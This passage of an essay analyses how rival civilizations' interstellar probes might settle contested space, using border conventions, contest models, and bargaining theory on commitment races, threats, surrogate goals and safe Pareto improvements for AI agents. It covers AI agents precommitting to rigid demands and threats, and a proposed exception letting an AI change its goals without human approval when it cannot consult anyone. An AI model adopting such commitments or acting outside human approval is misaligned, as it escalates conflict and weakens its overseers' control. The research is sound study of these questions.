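The bourgeois convention works only if both sides agree on who holds the prize. If each side independently gets this wrong with probability e, they fight with probability e(1 − e), and the average payoff falls to 20 − 50e(1 − e). When each is wrong 5% of the time, the average is about 17.6. When each is wrong 20% of the time, it is 12, no better than having no convention. Yet following the convention is still each side's best reply until the error rate reaches about 28%, so two sides could keep to it after it had stopped helping them. A probe that always resolves doubt in its own favour makes fights more likely, especially if its rival does the same.

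Probes from both sides might reach the same system at nearly the same time. If they land on opposite sides of the star, 10 astronomical units apart and 30 minutes apart in time, neither could have seen the other land before landing itself, because light takes 83 minutes to cross the gap. The two sides might not even agree on which probe landed first. In relativity, if no signal could have travelled from either of two events to the other, their order depends on how the observer is moving. Someone travelling in the direction from the earlier probe to the later one, at more than about 36% of light speed, would say that the later one landed first.

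Both sides could use the same standard of rest. Wright calls the frame of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left from the early universe, the most literally universal choice. A star might move at 300 kilometres a second in that frame. If one probe used the star's frame and the other used the background's, their estimates of the time between the two landings would differ by at most five seconds. For landings on opposite sides of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, the estimates could differ by a century.

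A more reliable test is whether light from the first landing could have reached the second site before the second landing. All observers agree on this, however they are moving, so the two sides don't need a shared clock. If it could, the side that landed first owns the system. Otherwise, the probes can treat the landings as a tie and divide the system equally, as Schelling's subjects divided the $100. In the Hawk-Dove game, sharing gives each side 20, the same as the average under the convention. A probe would have to defend its half, because a rival that expected it to give way in every tie could take everything.

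The test depends on what the later side could in principle have seen, and a small craft might land unnoticed. The later side would then have to estimate the landing date from what it found. A factory that has grown to a thousand times its original size is about 50 years old if its machines double in number every five years, but only about 40 if they double every four. An announcement on landing would help establish the date. A probe that wants the convention to protect it therefore has to give up some of the concealment that its defences rely on, though it could reveal its presence without revealing its strength.

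Shared astronomical clocks could make the records easier to compare. Vidal and colleagues note that millisecond pulsars, collapsed stars that spin very regularly, could serve as a time standard for billions of years. *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026) proposes that civilizations that have never communicated could use pairs of astronomical bursts as common reference points. They would still have to guess which pair to use. Neither method would prevent a side from forging an earlier date.

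The later probe must also be able to leave. In a model of interstellar settlement that Robin Hanson published in 1998, a craft has to commit to a target at some point on its journey, after which it is too weak to try another if someone else has taken that one. It would then have to fight or die, whatever its instructions. A probe meant to yield needs enough spare fuel to go elsewhere, which makes it heavier and slower.

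### Markers and unused systems

A beacon dropped by a probe flying past a star is a weaker claim than settlement. The energy needed to bring a 1,000-kilogram craft to half the speed of light could bring a million one-gram markers to the same speed, and the markers would not have to brake. If markers counted as claims, each side would scatter them as widely as it could, and most systems would have several claims and no occupant. A marker also can't defend a system, so a rival has little reason to expect resistance.

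Max Huber faced a similar question on Earth in 1928, when he arbitrated a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas. The United States had taken over Spain's claim, which rested on discovery. Huber held that discovery gave at most an incomplete title, which a state had to complete within a reasonable time by effective occupation. He awarded the island to the Netherlands, which had exercised authority there continuously and peacefully.

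The case shows why a rule based on occupation is attractive, but it is weak evidence that strangers would arrive at one. Both governments accepted the arbitrator, shared a body of law, and could argue about what a reasonable time was, whereas two civilizations that had never met could not have that argument. The island also had inhabitants, and the dispute was only over which foreign power would rule them. The safest policy is to assume that a rival will ignore markers, and to give the rival's markers no weight once it is clear that nobody is coming.

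A system that a rival claims but does not use is harder to judge. The rival might be saving the star for later, or it might have hidden switched-off factories in distant orbits, as a careful defender would. Either way, the system would look abandoned from outside. Huber accepted that a state can't exercise its authority at every moment in every part of its territory, and the same is true of a civilization that holds a galaxy.

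The probe could treat a whole galaxy as held if the rival had started working in any part of it early enough for light from that work to arrive before the probe landed. Both sides can see where a galaxy ends because empty space surrounds it. If both landed in the same galaxy too close together in time for either to have known about the other, each star could go to whoever settled it first. For example, two probes that land 100,000 light years apart on opposite sides of a galaxy tie if they land within 100,000 years of each other. The probe should still keep something active in every system it wants, in case the rival counts unused stars as free.

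### Other ways to draw the line

First settlement has several competitors.

| Rule | What a probe needs to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First settlement | Who is already there | It rewards racing |
| Equal distance between origins | Where the rival started | The older side has to give up settled space |
| Equal volumes | Everything that each side will ever hold | Nobody on the border can work it out |
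| Empty buffer zone | How wide the zone is | Whoever enters first gains |

Equal distance and first settlement give the same border if two civilizations start at the same time and expand at the same speed. Otherwise first settlement produces Olson's curved border, which lies closer to the younger side's home. In the earlier example, with homes a billion light years apart and a head start of 100 million years, the two borders are 25 million light years apart. Equal distance would require the older side to hand over more than 10,000 galaxies in the part of the border where the first contacts happen, all settled by its probes before they knew that the rule applied.

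The younger side also has to know where the older one began. If it misplaces the origin by 20 million light years along the line between them, the border moves by 10 million, which is more than the typical gap between neighbouring galaxies. Spain and Portugal had a similar problem after the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, which divided the lands beyond Europe along a meridian 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. The treaty did not say which island to measure from, and navigators could not measure longitude accurately, so the two disputed the Moluccas, on the other side of the world, until a second treaty in 1529. Other European powers did not accept the division, and the people who lived in those lands had no part in it. Spain and Portugal also negotiated their line, so the case doesn't show that two strangers could guess the same one.

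Dividing space into equal volumes would require the largest transfers, though it may sound like the fairest rule. In the earlier case, a younger civilization starts to expand just as it first sees its neighbour's expansion, a billion light years away, and both fronts move at half the speed of light. Olson's formulas give the older side about 2,270 cubic billion light years and the younger side 690. To make them equal, the older side would have to give up about a third of its volume, much of it space that it would not reach for billions of years. Any third civilization would change the totals. Equal shares make more sense for one star system, where both sides can measure everything they are dividing.

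An empty buffer zone would keep the two sides out of the same systems, where attack is easiest and misunderstandings are most dangerous. A civilization that left the outer 1% of its radius empty would give up about 3% of its volume (1 − 0.99³). For a radius of 500 million light years, though, that buffer would be only 5 million light years deep, less than the roughly 8 million between neighbouring galaxies. Leaving a full layer of galaxies empty would mean giving up nearly 5% of the volume.

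Without talks, neither side could guess how wide a buffer the other expected, and each would gain by settling the buffer if the other stayed out. Under first settlement, space that one side leaves empty goes to whoever takes it. There is already a natural gap between galaxies. Inside a shared galaxy, a probe can still avoid stars where a rival is building, without any agreement about width.

### The waste of racing

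A first-settlement rule rewards whoever arrives sooner, so it encourages both sides to spend resources on speed that they could have used elsewhere. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what happens if nobody can enforce ownership of empty systems and colonies differ in what they value. If each colony at the leading edge produces more than one surviving daughter colony, some can travel faster, accept more losses on the way and pull ahead, and their descendants become the new leading edge. This continues until, on average, only one of the craft each colony launches survives to found another.

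At that point, the colonies at the edge put nearly everything they produce into launching craft that are lost. Those who fall behind inherit the same priorities and use what they find to catch up. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson's model covers competition among colonies whose values can change. A home civilization that copies its instructions accurately can stop its own colonies from racing one another, but it can't stop a rival from racing. Hanson says he did not model a wave meeting an opposing one, and he leaves property rights and coordination among colonies for later work. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked him whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone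 would have to work out a model.

A simple contest model gives a rough idea of how much two rivals might waste. Suppose the unclaimed space is worth 1 and each side's share of it equals its share of their combined spending. A side that spends x against a rival that spends y gains x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium each spends 1/4, so they split the space equally and use up half its value. If shares depend less strongly on spending, with xʳ and yʳ replacing x and y in the fraction and r below 1, each side spends r/4 and together they lose r/2.

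For speed, r depends on how fast the craft already are. Each side's share of the line between the two homes is proportional to its speed, so r measures how much extra speed a little more energy gives. At half the speed of light, r is about 0.4, so the two sides waste around 20% of the value. Between 0.9 and 0.99 of light speed, r is about 0.06 and the loss is around 3%. If only one side sped up from 0.9 to 0.99, it would need 4.7 times as much energy per kilogram and would move the border by only 24 million light years if the homes were a billion light years apart. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would take 3.5 times as much energy again and gain about two million light years against a rival still at 0.99. Civilizations could also waste resources by sending more craft or building them faster, so these loss estimates are probably too low.

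Some of this haste would happen without a rival, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. By Olson's figures, even a civilization that set out today at the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 16.7 billion light years away. The border rule therefore wastes only the resources used for haste beyond what a lone civilization would use.

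Racing also does not prevent a civilization from using the space well afterwards. Instructions about what to build once the frontier has closed would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. But the civilization could not recover the energy and material it had already used for speed.

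A border at equal distance from both homes would remove the reward for speed there, but only if the faster side gave back what it had reached beyond the midpoint. A probe can't know before contact whether its rival will do that. If one side slowed from 0.5 to 0.4 of light speed, hoping its rival would give that territory back, and the rival kept it, the border would move 56 million light years toward the slower side's home.

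## Bargaining positions fixed in advance

A border rule works only if the rival follows the same one. If it doesn't, or if the rule doesn't settle the case, the two sides have to negotiate a division, and each probe arrives with instructions about how much to ask for and what to refuse. A home civilization might want to make those instructions as inflexible as possible, because a negotiator who can't give way often gets more.

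### Why it can pay to bind oneself

Schelling used the sale of a house to show how a buyer can gain by giving up his freedom to pay more. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer, and the seller could get only $15,000 from anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. The seller knows this, so he does best to accept $16,000.

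The bet helps only if the seller learns of it before binding himself. If he has already made a similar bet not to sell for less than $19,000, the sale falls through, although both wanted it.

A policy sealed at launch usually fails this condition, because the rival could at best infer what policy a civilization like ours would write. A large fixed demand therefore helps only against rivals whose probes are instructed to work out what the other side cannot change and choose the best response to it.

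Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, so each expects 0.4 from war. A probe that can't accept less than 0.6 gets 0.6 from an adaptable rival, which is 0.1 more than an equal split. Against a rival that insists on half, it ends up at war and expects 0.4, which is 0.1 less than an equal split. Against a rival that also demands 0.6, it expects 0.4, but so would a probe that insisted on half. Demanding 0.6 therefore does better than insisting on half only if adaptable rivals outnumber those that insist on half. This holds however much a war destroys, because the gain and the loss change together. Adaptable rivals may be rare, since designers who expect others to commit in advance have a good reason not to build a probe that yields to whoever committed first.

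Both sides' probes could announce their demands by radio before the fronts meet, but each side might commit before hearing the other's demand. In the earlier example, two civilizations a billion light years apart start expanding at the same time at half the speed of light. The leading probes on each side first see the rival about 670 million years later. If both sides commit to a demand at that moment and announce it, each announcement takes about 220 million years to reach the other's front, so both are already committed when they hear the other's demand. A radio message also doesn't prove that the sender's probes can't back down.

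Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that choose purely by expected consequences want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. Such agents ignore history, so they don't care whether someone deliberately arranged the bad choice they face. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any threat they believe. Whoever commits first can control what the other does. He adds that an agent yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it decides, so "first" does not refer to clock time. A commitment made a million years ago has no force over a probe that has never heard of it.

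Such agents would do better as a group if they learned about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each does better individually by committing early, when it knows least. Kokotajlo called his claims strong but weakly held and said he was not certain that the problem was big, though by 2020 he thought it was among the most important to work on.

### Two fair divisions that do not fit together

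In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about commitment races for a while and then change themselves so that they will resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Suppose a star system holds 100 units of material. A can use all of it, while B can use at most 50. Each side's payoff is the amount it uses, and both get nothing if talks fail. With A's payoff written first, the best available outcomes run from (0, 50) through (50, 50) to (100, 0).

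John Nash's 1950 solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get if talks failed. Here that is 50 each, with a product of 2,500. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get up to 100 and B up to 50, so A gets twice as much as B, or about 67 to B's 33.

Both rules are reasonable. If B could use all 100 units, the two sides would be in identical positions and both rules would give them 50 each. If B could use only 50, Nash's rule would still give them 50 each, because B would have lost only options that nobody was going to choose. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give A more than half, because the most B could get would have halved.

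If each side insists on the rule that favours it, A demands 67 and B demands 50, and there isn't enough to satisfy both.

| | B insists on 50 | B accepts 33 |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 67 | 0 and 0 | 67 and 33 |
| A accepts 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 33, with 17 units left over |

This can happen even if neither side is greedy. A civilization could sincerely adopt one of the rules before launch, without knowing whether it would be in A's position or B's. Two such civilizations clash only if the one that uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule turns out to be A. If it is B, it asks for 33 while the other asks for 50, which leaves 17 units unclaimed.

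But the bargaining positions would probably be similar at every contact along a border, because they depend on what each civilization wants and how much of it. Probes with the same instructions would then make the same clashing demands almost everywhere, including in the roughly 4,000 galaxies from the earlier example where no probe can learn of another contact before making its own.

### Refusing threats

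A probe might have orders never to give in to a threat. A rival that knows this gains nothing by threatening, and wastes resources if it carries the threat out. The orders do not help against a rival that doesn't know about them, or one whose probes are already committed to carrying out their threats. They also require a definition of what counts as a threat.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat in which someone demands an asset and says she will otherwise do something harmful that she would have no interest in doing for its own sake. With a hard offer, the bargainer does have an interest in carrying out the alternative. In the earlier example from Fearon's theory, A expects 0.5 from war. If A asks for 0.5 and says it will fight if offered less, it is only describing its alternative. If A asks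 for 0.7 and says it will fight rather than take 0.6, it is making a threat, because it expects less from war than the 0.6 it would be turning down.

B can tell a good-faith demand from extortion only if it knows what A expects from war. In the earlier case of the defender with hidden forces, the rival expects 0.8 from war and can demand 0.8 in good faith. The defender thinks war would give the rival only 0.3, so it mistakes the demand for extortion. If the defender's policy is to punish extortion more harshly than disagreement, the rival will receive the harsher punishment for an honest mistake.

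In Kokotajlo's example, two systems that both refuse to give in to bullies fight because they define bullying differently. A probe that refuses anything below its own idea of a fair share is, in effect, demanding that share.

### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a less rigid form of refusal in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer offers him only $4, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, no matter how early it committed to the demand.

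The responder also loses, averaging about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by always accepting. One time in six, neither side gets any of the $10. The losses grow with the demand. If the proposer asks for $9, the responder accepts only 5 times in 9.

This works fairly well for A and B, who disagree about what is fair. B thinks 50 is a fair share for A, so it should give in to A's demand for 67 three times in four. A thinks 33 is fair for B, so it should give in to B's demand for 50 two times in three. If each decides independently, both refuse in one contact out of twelve. A averages 50 and B averages 33, so neither gets more than the other thinks it deserves. About 330 of 4,000 contacts would fail, whereas all 4,000 would fail under two rigid policies.

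The formula changes if failure means a war that the proposer might win. If A's fair share is F, it demands d, and it expects w from war, B can safely accept with probability

q = (F − w)/(d − w).

Suppose that F is 0.6 and w is 0.5, as in Fearon's example, and that A demands 0.65. To keep A from gaining by this demand, B can accept at most two times in three. If B ignored the value of war to A and accepted with probability 0.6/0.65, or 92% of the time, A would average about 0.64 instead of 0.6. So B again needs to know what A expects from war, and the more A expects, the more often B has to refuse.

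If the policy is sealed, a rival in a single meeting sees a refusal or an acceptance but not the probability behind it. The rule therefore deters excessive demands only if the rival's designers expected something like it. Otherwise it just limits the damage, because the probe gives in more often than a rigid one would.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposes punishing excessive demands in proportion to the excess (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Two sides each commit to a share of a pie before seeing the other's commitment. Each side then destroys any part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand leaves, plus another half point for every point it ends up short of its own demand. If both ask for 51%, each ends up with 47%, so a two-point overlap destroys six points of the pie.

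The post treats this as reassuring, and it is when the overlap is small. If each side demands d per cent, this rule leaves each with 200 − 3d per cent. Each side keeps 20% if both demand 60%, and nothing if both demand two thirds. The method therefore relies on both sides having similar ideas of what is fair. It also assumes that each can destroy a measured part of what the other holds. Two civilizations separated by a void might manage this crudely, by making fixed sites unusable.

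### Commitments that depend on the other side's policy

Agents that can read each other's instructions have more options. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each could commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Neither could then gain by cheating. Game theorists call the study of such agents open-source game theory.

An AI could commit to demanding 60% of a contested resource unless the other side has already made an incompatible commitment. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) explains why this may fail. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. Each AI may keep its demand unconditional because it expects the other to exploit any visible willingness to back down by making high demands. In the agenda's example, two AIs each lock their successors into demanding 60% before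 they can verify what the other has done.

Macé and colleagues point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that when two sides can read each other's instructions, aggressive commitments can become easier to believe and so more attractive.

Two probes would find such inspection difficult. A rival could transmit its source code, but the transmission doesn't show that its machines run that code, or that other machines behind them follow it. Opening the message also exposes the probe to a software attack. A probe can more safely base its conduct on what it sees, for example by stopping at the edge of a galaxy if the rival also stops. That would be closer to a convention than a bargain.

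### Staying open to revision

Before launch, the home civilization could also fix a procedure for choosing a demand, rather than the demand itself, and let the probes apply it after studying the rival. The probes might have hundreds of millions of years to do this, and would avoid a mistake that the designers might have made in ignorance.

But a side willing to revise its position has the same weakness as one that makes conditional demands. If the rival expects it to give way, the rival has a reason to commit to a larger demand. Limiting the reasons for which the probe may revise its demand partly solves this. The probe could lower its demand on discovering that it had overestimated its strength, or that the rival had a better argument about fairness, but not merely because the rival had made itself unable to compromise. In the example with 100 units, B might switch to the Kalai-Smorodinsky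 rule because the argument for it was convincing, but not because A was committed to it.

In practice, a rival's arguments are hard to distinguish from its commitments, because it can present a commitment as an argument. A persuasive rival can also exploit a probe's willingness to be convinced. Who may approve a change in the probe's position is a separate question.

### Making a clash less destructive

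Unlike all of these remedies, which try to make the two sides' demands compatible, a safe Pareto improvement leaves the demands alone and changes what happens when they clash. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would have played. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to play a game for them and can coordinate on what instructions to give. They ask whether any instructions improve on telling each representative to do its best. Home civilizations that send probes are in a similar position, except that two that have never met can't coordinate.

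In Fearon's example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and expects 0.5 from war, while B expects 0.3. Suppose both probes follow their usual instructions, but hold Powell's lottery at the same odds whenever those instructions would start a war. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, so each gains 0.1 every time their demands clash, without having to agree on a fair split.

Replacing war with a lottery is a safe improvement only if both probes keep bargaining as if war would follow failed talks. Suppose they would have settled on 0.65 for A. If B knows that failed talks will lead to a lottery, it can hold out for 0.4, leaving A with 0.6 and worse off than without the lottery. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the idea as reducing the losses from conflict while committing to bargain as if the losses were the same.

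The lottery also requires each probe to verify that the other carries the same instruction, because a probe that stood down for the draw could lose everything to a rival that did not. Each must also verify that the loser will hand over the prize, which was Powell's difficulty, and that neither side can influence the draw.

The two sides also have to agree on the lottery's odds, and some wars begin because they disagree about their chances of winning. The rival that expects 0.8 from war would reject any lottery that gave it less than an 80% chance, and the defender, which expects 0.5, would reject any that gave the rival more than 50%. The lottery can help when probes have incompatible orders, but not when the two sides disagree about who would win. The Center's agenda also describes a simulated conflict that could decide the outcome when bargaining fails. A simulation can't set the odds fairly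 unless each side reveals its true strength, including the weapons it has hidden to survive a surprise attack.

Another proposal has the two sides fall back to a less harmful outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who choose computer programs to act for them. Under a method called renegotiation, each program behaves as it originally would unless the result would be a clash and the other program can also renegotiate. In that case, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if the proposals match. According to the Center, under the paper's conditions no player ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

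For the two sides who demand 67 and 50, this suggests a natural fallback in which each gets what it would have had by giving in completely. A would get 50 and B would get 33, which wastes 17 units instead of all 100.

A fallback can still involve conflict. In one of the Center's examples, two agents make incompatible demands, and one of them would trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both instead attempt a takeover without using the device. Probes that can't avoid fighting over a star system might similarly agree to leave its star usable.

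### Why a softer landing could raise demands

A home civilization that expects a fallback has less reason to write modest demands. Suppose A can be sure of a settlement worth 0.6 but is considering demanding 0.7. If B's refusal would lead to a war worth 0.5 to A, the higher demand is better only if B accepts it more than half the time. If refusal would instead lead to a lottery worth 0.6 to A, any chance of acceptance is enough. The fallback of 50 and 33 has the same effect, because A is guaranteed at least 50 and so loses nothing by demanding 67.

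A counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center says that it will join only if taking part does not encourage the other side to demand more, and suggests two ways to define this. Under the first, a side's demands must not depend on whether its counterpart takes part. Under the second, they must not depend on whether the side believes that its counterpart will take part. The Center has not settled which is necessary. A probe would have great trouble proving to a rival that it meets the second condition, because it would have to show what its designers believed a million years earlier.

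### Deflecting threats to something worthless

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate surrogate goals with a business rivalry. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Alice is no worse off than if she had threatened to run the advertisements, whereas a policy of refusing all threats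 would hurt her.

In space, a rival could threaten to fire a laser harmlessly into empty sky, using as much energy as it would have used to melt a probe's factories. The probe would have to give in exactly as often as it would to save the factories, and the rival would have to believe this. A rival with no reason to prefer the harmless threat may still aim at the factories. The Center therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention making it slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, which could hurt the agent's owner if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal. A rival that has never heard of the surrogate goal will threaten the factories, and the probe is then no worse off than if it had no such goal.

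Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents built on language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that was equally costly to carry out. Just telling the models about the surrogate goal worked poorly, but training them on examples worked well, as did a procedure with three prompts. In the first, the model was asked whether there was a surrogate threat. In the second, it translated that threat into the ordinary one. In the third, which did not mention surrogate goals, it responded to the translation. This procedure caused the fewest side effects. In situations without a threat, where the agent could stop money from being burned, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

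This is modest evidence that designers can give an agent a surrogate goal without much changing the rest of its behaviour. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a target might also take steps to counter a threat, and that it is unclear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would then be. A probe under attack could disperse, hide or shoot back, and none of these has an obvious equivalent when the rival is firing at empty space.

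### Choosing among improvements

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work out what else agents could achieve if they could pay each other. They use a token game, in which the players choose moves that have no effect in themselves and commit in advance to act in certain ways depending on the result. In one example, a version of Chicken, each driver can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this alone, because swerving always gives player 2 a higher payoff.

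In the token game, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The token game only rescales each player's payoffs, which keeps the strategic structure the same, so players should choose as they would have before. If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the token game, player 2 really concedes and player 1 pays it 3 of the 8. If both dare, a random draw makes them really clash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces.

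To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made improvements larger and much more common. But their model lets players transfer unlimited payoffs without loss. Two civilizations could perhaps pay each other in galaxies, but a galaxy may be worth more to one side than to the other.

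More options also give the players more to disagree about, because the same game often has several possible improvements, each better for one side, and the players have to settle on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments tends to make this choice harder. Two probes could therefore disagree over which improvement to use, just as they could over whether to use Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The stakes would be smaller, since either improvement would be better than what they would have done without it.

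Players also need reason to believe that the other side will act on the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with commitments that others can verify afterwards. Verification may take hours between probes in one star system, but it takes millions of years between galaxies.

### Whether capable agents would solve the problem unaided

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they face an apparently committed opponent. An agent that rejects unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable gives nobody a reason to race. He doubts that two perfectly rational superintelligences would let the first mover take $9 out of $10.

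Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with almost all of this, which was why he had limited his claim to consequentialists in the narrow sense. He expects truly rational agents to handle such cases safely. He is less confident about the AIs people will actually build, because most experts, if asked for an account of rationality, would give one that is consequentialist in his narrow sense. An AI might adopt such an account early on and be caught in a race before it could improve.

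Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

Another participant objected that a fair-minded agent is as exposed as anyone to a rival that committed early. The rival may have bound itself to be unfair because it reasoned that compromising to avoid conflict would weaken its bargaining power. Refusing such a rival keeps it from profiting, but it can still fight. Kokotajlo accepted much of this but remains fairly optimistic, partly because an agent is less tempted to bully when it expects to meet more opponents who resist.

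The 2025 post on punishing excess made the most confident case that superintelligent agents would have plenty of time to think before looking at each other's commitments. Its writer gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later changed the post again to report a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do well to make an exception and yield to a rival that had committed without knowing about the exception. If so, committing blindly could be the winning strategy after all, and the race to commit would start again.

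How well probes bargain depends on how capable their designers were at launch. A civilization may be extremely wise by the time its front meets a rival's, but the probes at the front may still be following rules it wrote when it was young. Later corrections can catch up with the probes, as long as the original rules let them accept changes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point about AI. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because people or AIs might first make commitments that rule them out. For example, an AI's developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no one could approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone.

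The Center plans to test when current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements, and has found the models mostly poor at reasoning about them. It estimates that the equivalent of about two and a half people work in the field full time.

According to the Center, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If so, the home civilization would have to write the surrogate goal into the policy before any demand. A rule that probes may never depart from their orders without approval from home would cause the same trouble as the developers' ban. The designers could add an exception that lets a probe accept a fallback both sides prefer to the fight its orders would otherwise start. They could write this exception without knowing anything about the rival, but it would help only if the rival's designers had written something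 similar.

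## What the rival wants and what it is owed

No matter how two probes divide a region, the rival will hold part of it, and the home civilization may care a great deal about what happens there. How far the home civilization's policy should yield depends on whether the rival has interests that count morally, whether it has a claim to what it has settled, and how well it uses space compared with the home civilization. A rival may do well on one of these counts and badly on another. An AI that feels nothing may have no interests of its own and still run habitats full of contented creatures. A people capable of joy and pain may fill its galaxies with cruelty, yet its members' pain would still matter, and it may have settled there first.

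### Interests and claims

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats the safety of an AI and its moral status (whether its interests matter for its own sake) as separate problems. A rival that threatens the home civilization may still be able to suffer. Even if the AI directing the rival's machines has no experiences, there may be other minds in the same star system that do. If a probe estimates a 1% chance that a habitat holds a billion such minds, destroying it would kill ten million of them on average. A rival could exploit this by claiming that every factory is full of people. To guard against that, the policy can let the possible presence of minds limit how a probe fights, for example by having it spare anything that looks like a habitat, but not decide who gets the star system.

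Each side has a practical reason to respect the other's holdings, which is the convention of first settlement, and a moral one. The moral reason is that minds that have lived in a galaxy for millions of years depend on it in a way that newcomers don't. Their claim can't rest on how well they use the galaxy, because each side would judge by its own values and usually prefer its own use. If both sides' default policy were to seize any system they thought they could use better than its holder, they would claim the same systems and fight over them.

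### What is lost when someone else fills the space

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, proposes a formula for the value of a civilization's future when others would fill some of the same space:

sp(v − qa).

Here s is the volume the civilization would settle, p is its chance of surviving long enough to do so, and v is the value of each unit of volume it holds. The value of a unit held by others is a, and q is the share of s that others would otherwise have taken.

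To estimate q, Finnveden simulated civilizations spreading at 80% of light speed. On average, a civilization from Earth would be the first to reach about 5% of the space it could ever reach. Without it, others would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. When he varied the assumptions, the share others would have taken ranged from roughly 50% to 80%.

The formula simplifies for a probe at a border, because the rival is already there and will probably take whatever the probe gives up. For a contested galaxy, q is therefore close to one, and ceding the galaxy loses about v − a.

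| Value of the rival's use | Value of the home civilization's survival, compared with a case where others' use is worth nothing | Loss from ceding one contested galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the home civilization's | 36% | Nothing |
| Half as good | 68% | Half its value |
| Worth nothing | 100% | All its value |
| As bad as the home civilization's is good | 164% | Twice its value |

A later paper, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (Riché 2025), puts the share that others would take higher. It gets 84% by measuring areas on graphs from Tristan Cook's extension of the grabby-aliens model, and gives Finnveden's 64% as the cautious figure. Both figures depend on a disputed way of counting choices. A universe with more civilizations contains more people in exactly our situation, making the same choice. Someone who counts all those choices as their own should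 act as if the universe were crowded, because that is where the choice matters most. That reason disappears if they count only what their own act causes, and Riché finds that on this view the claim that others would take most of our space is mostly wrong. The dispute affects how much a civilization should spend on its own survival, but it matters much less for a probe that can already see the rival.

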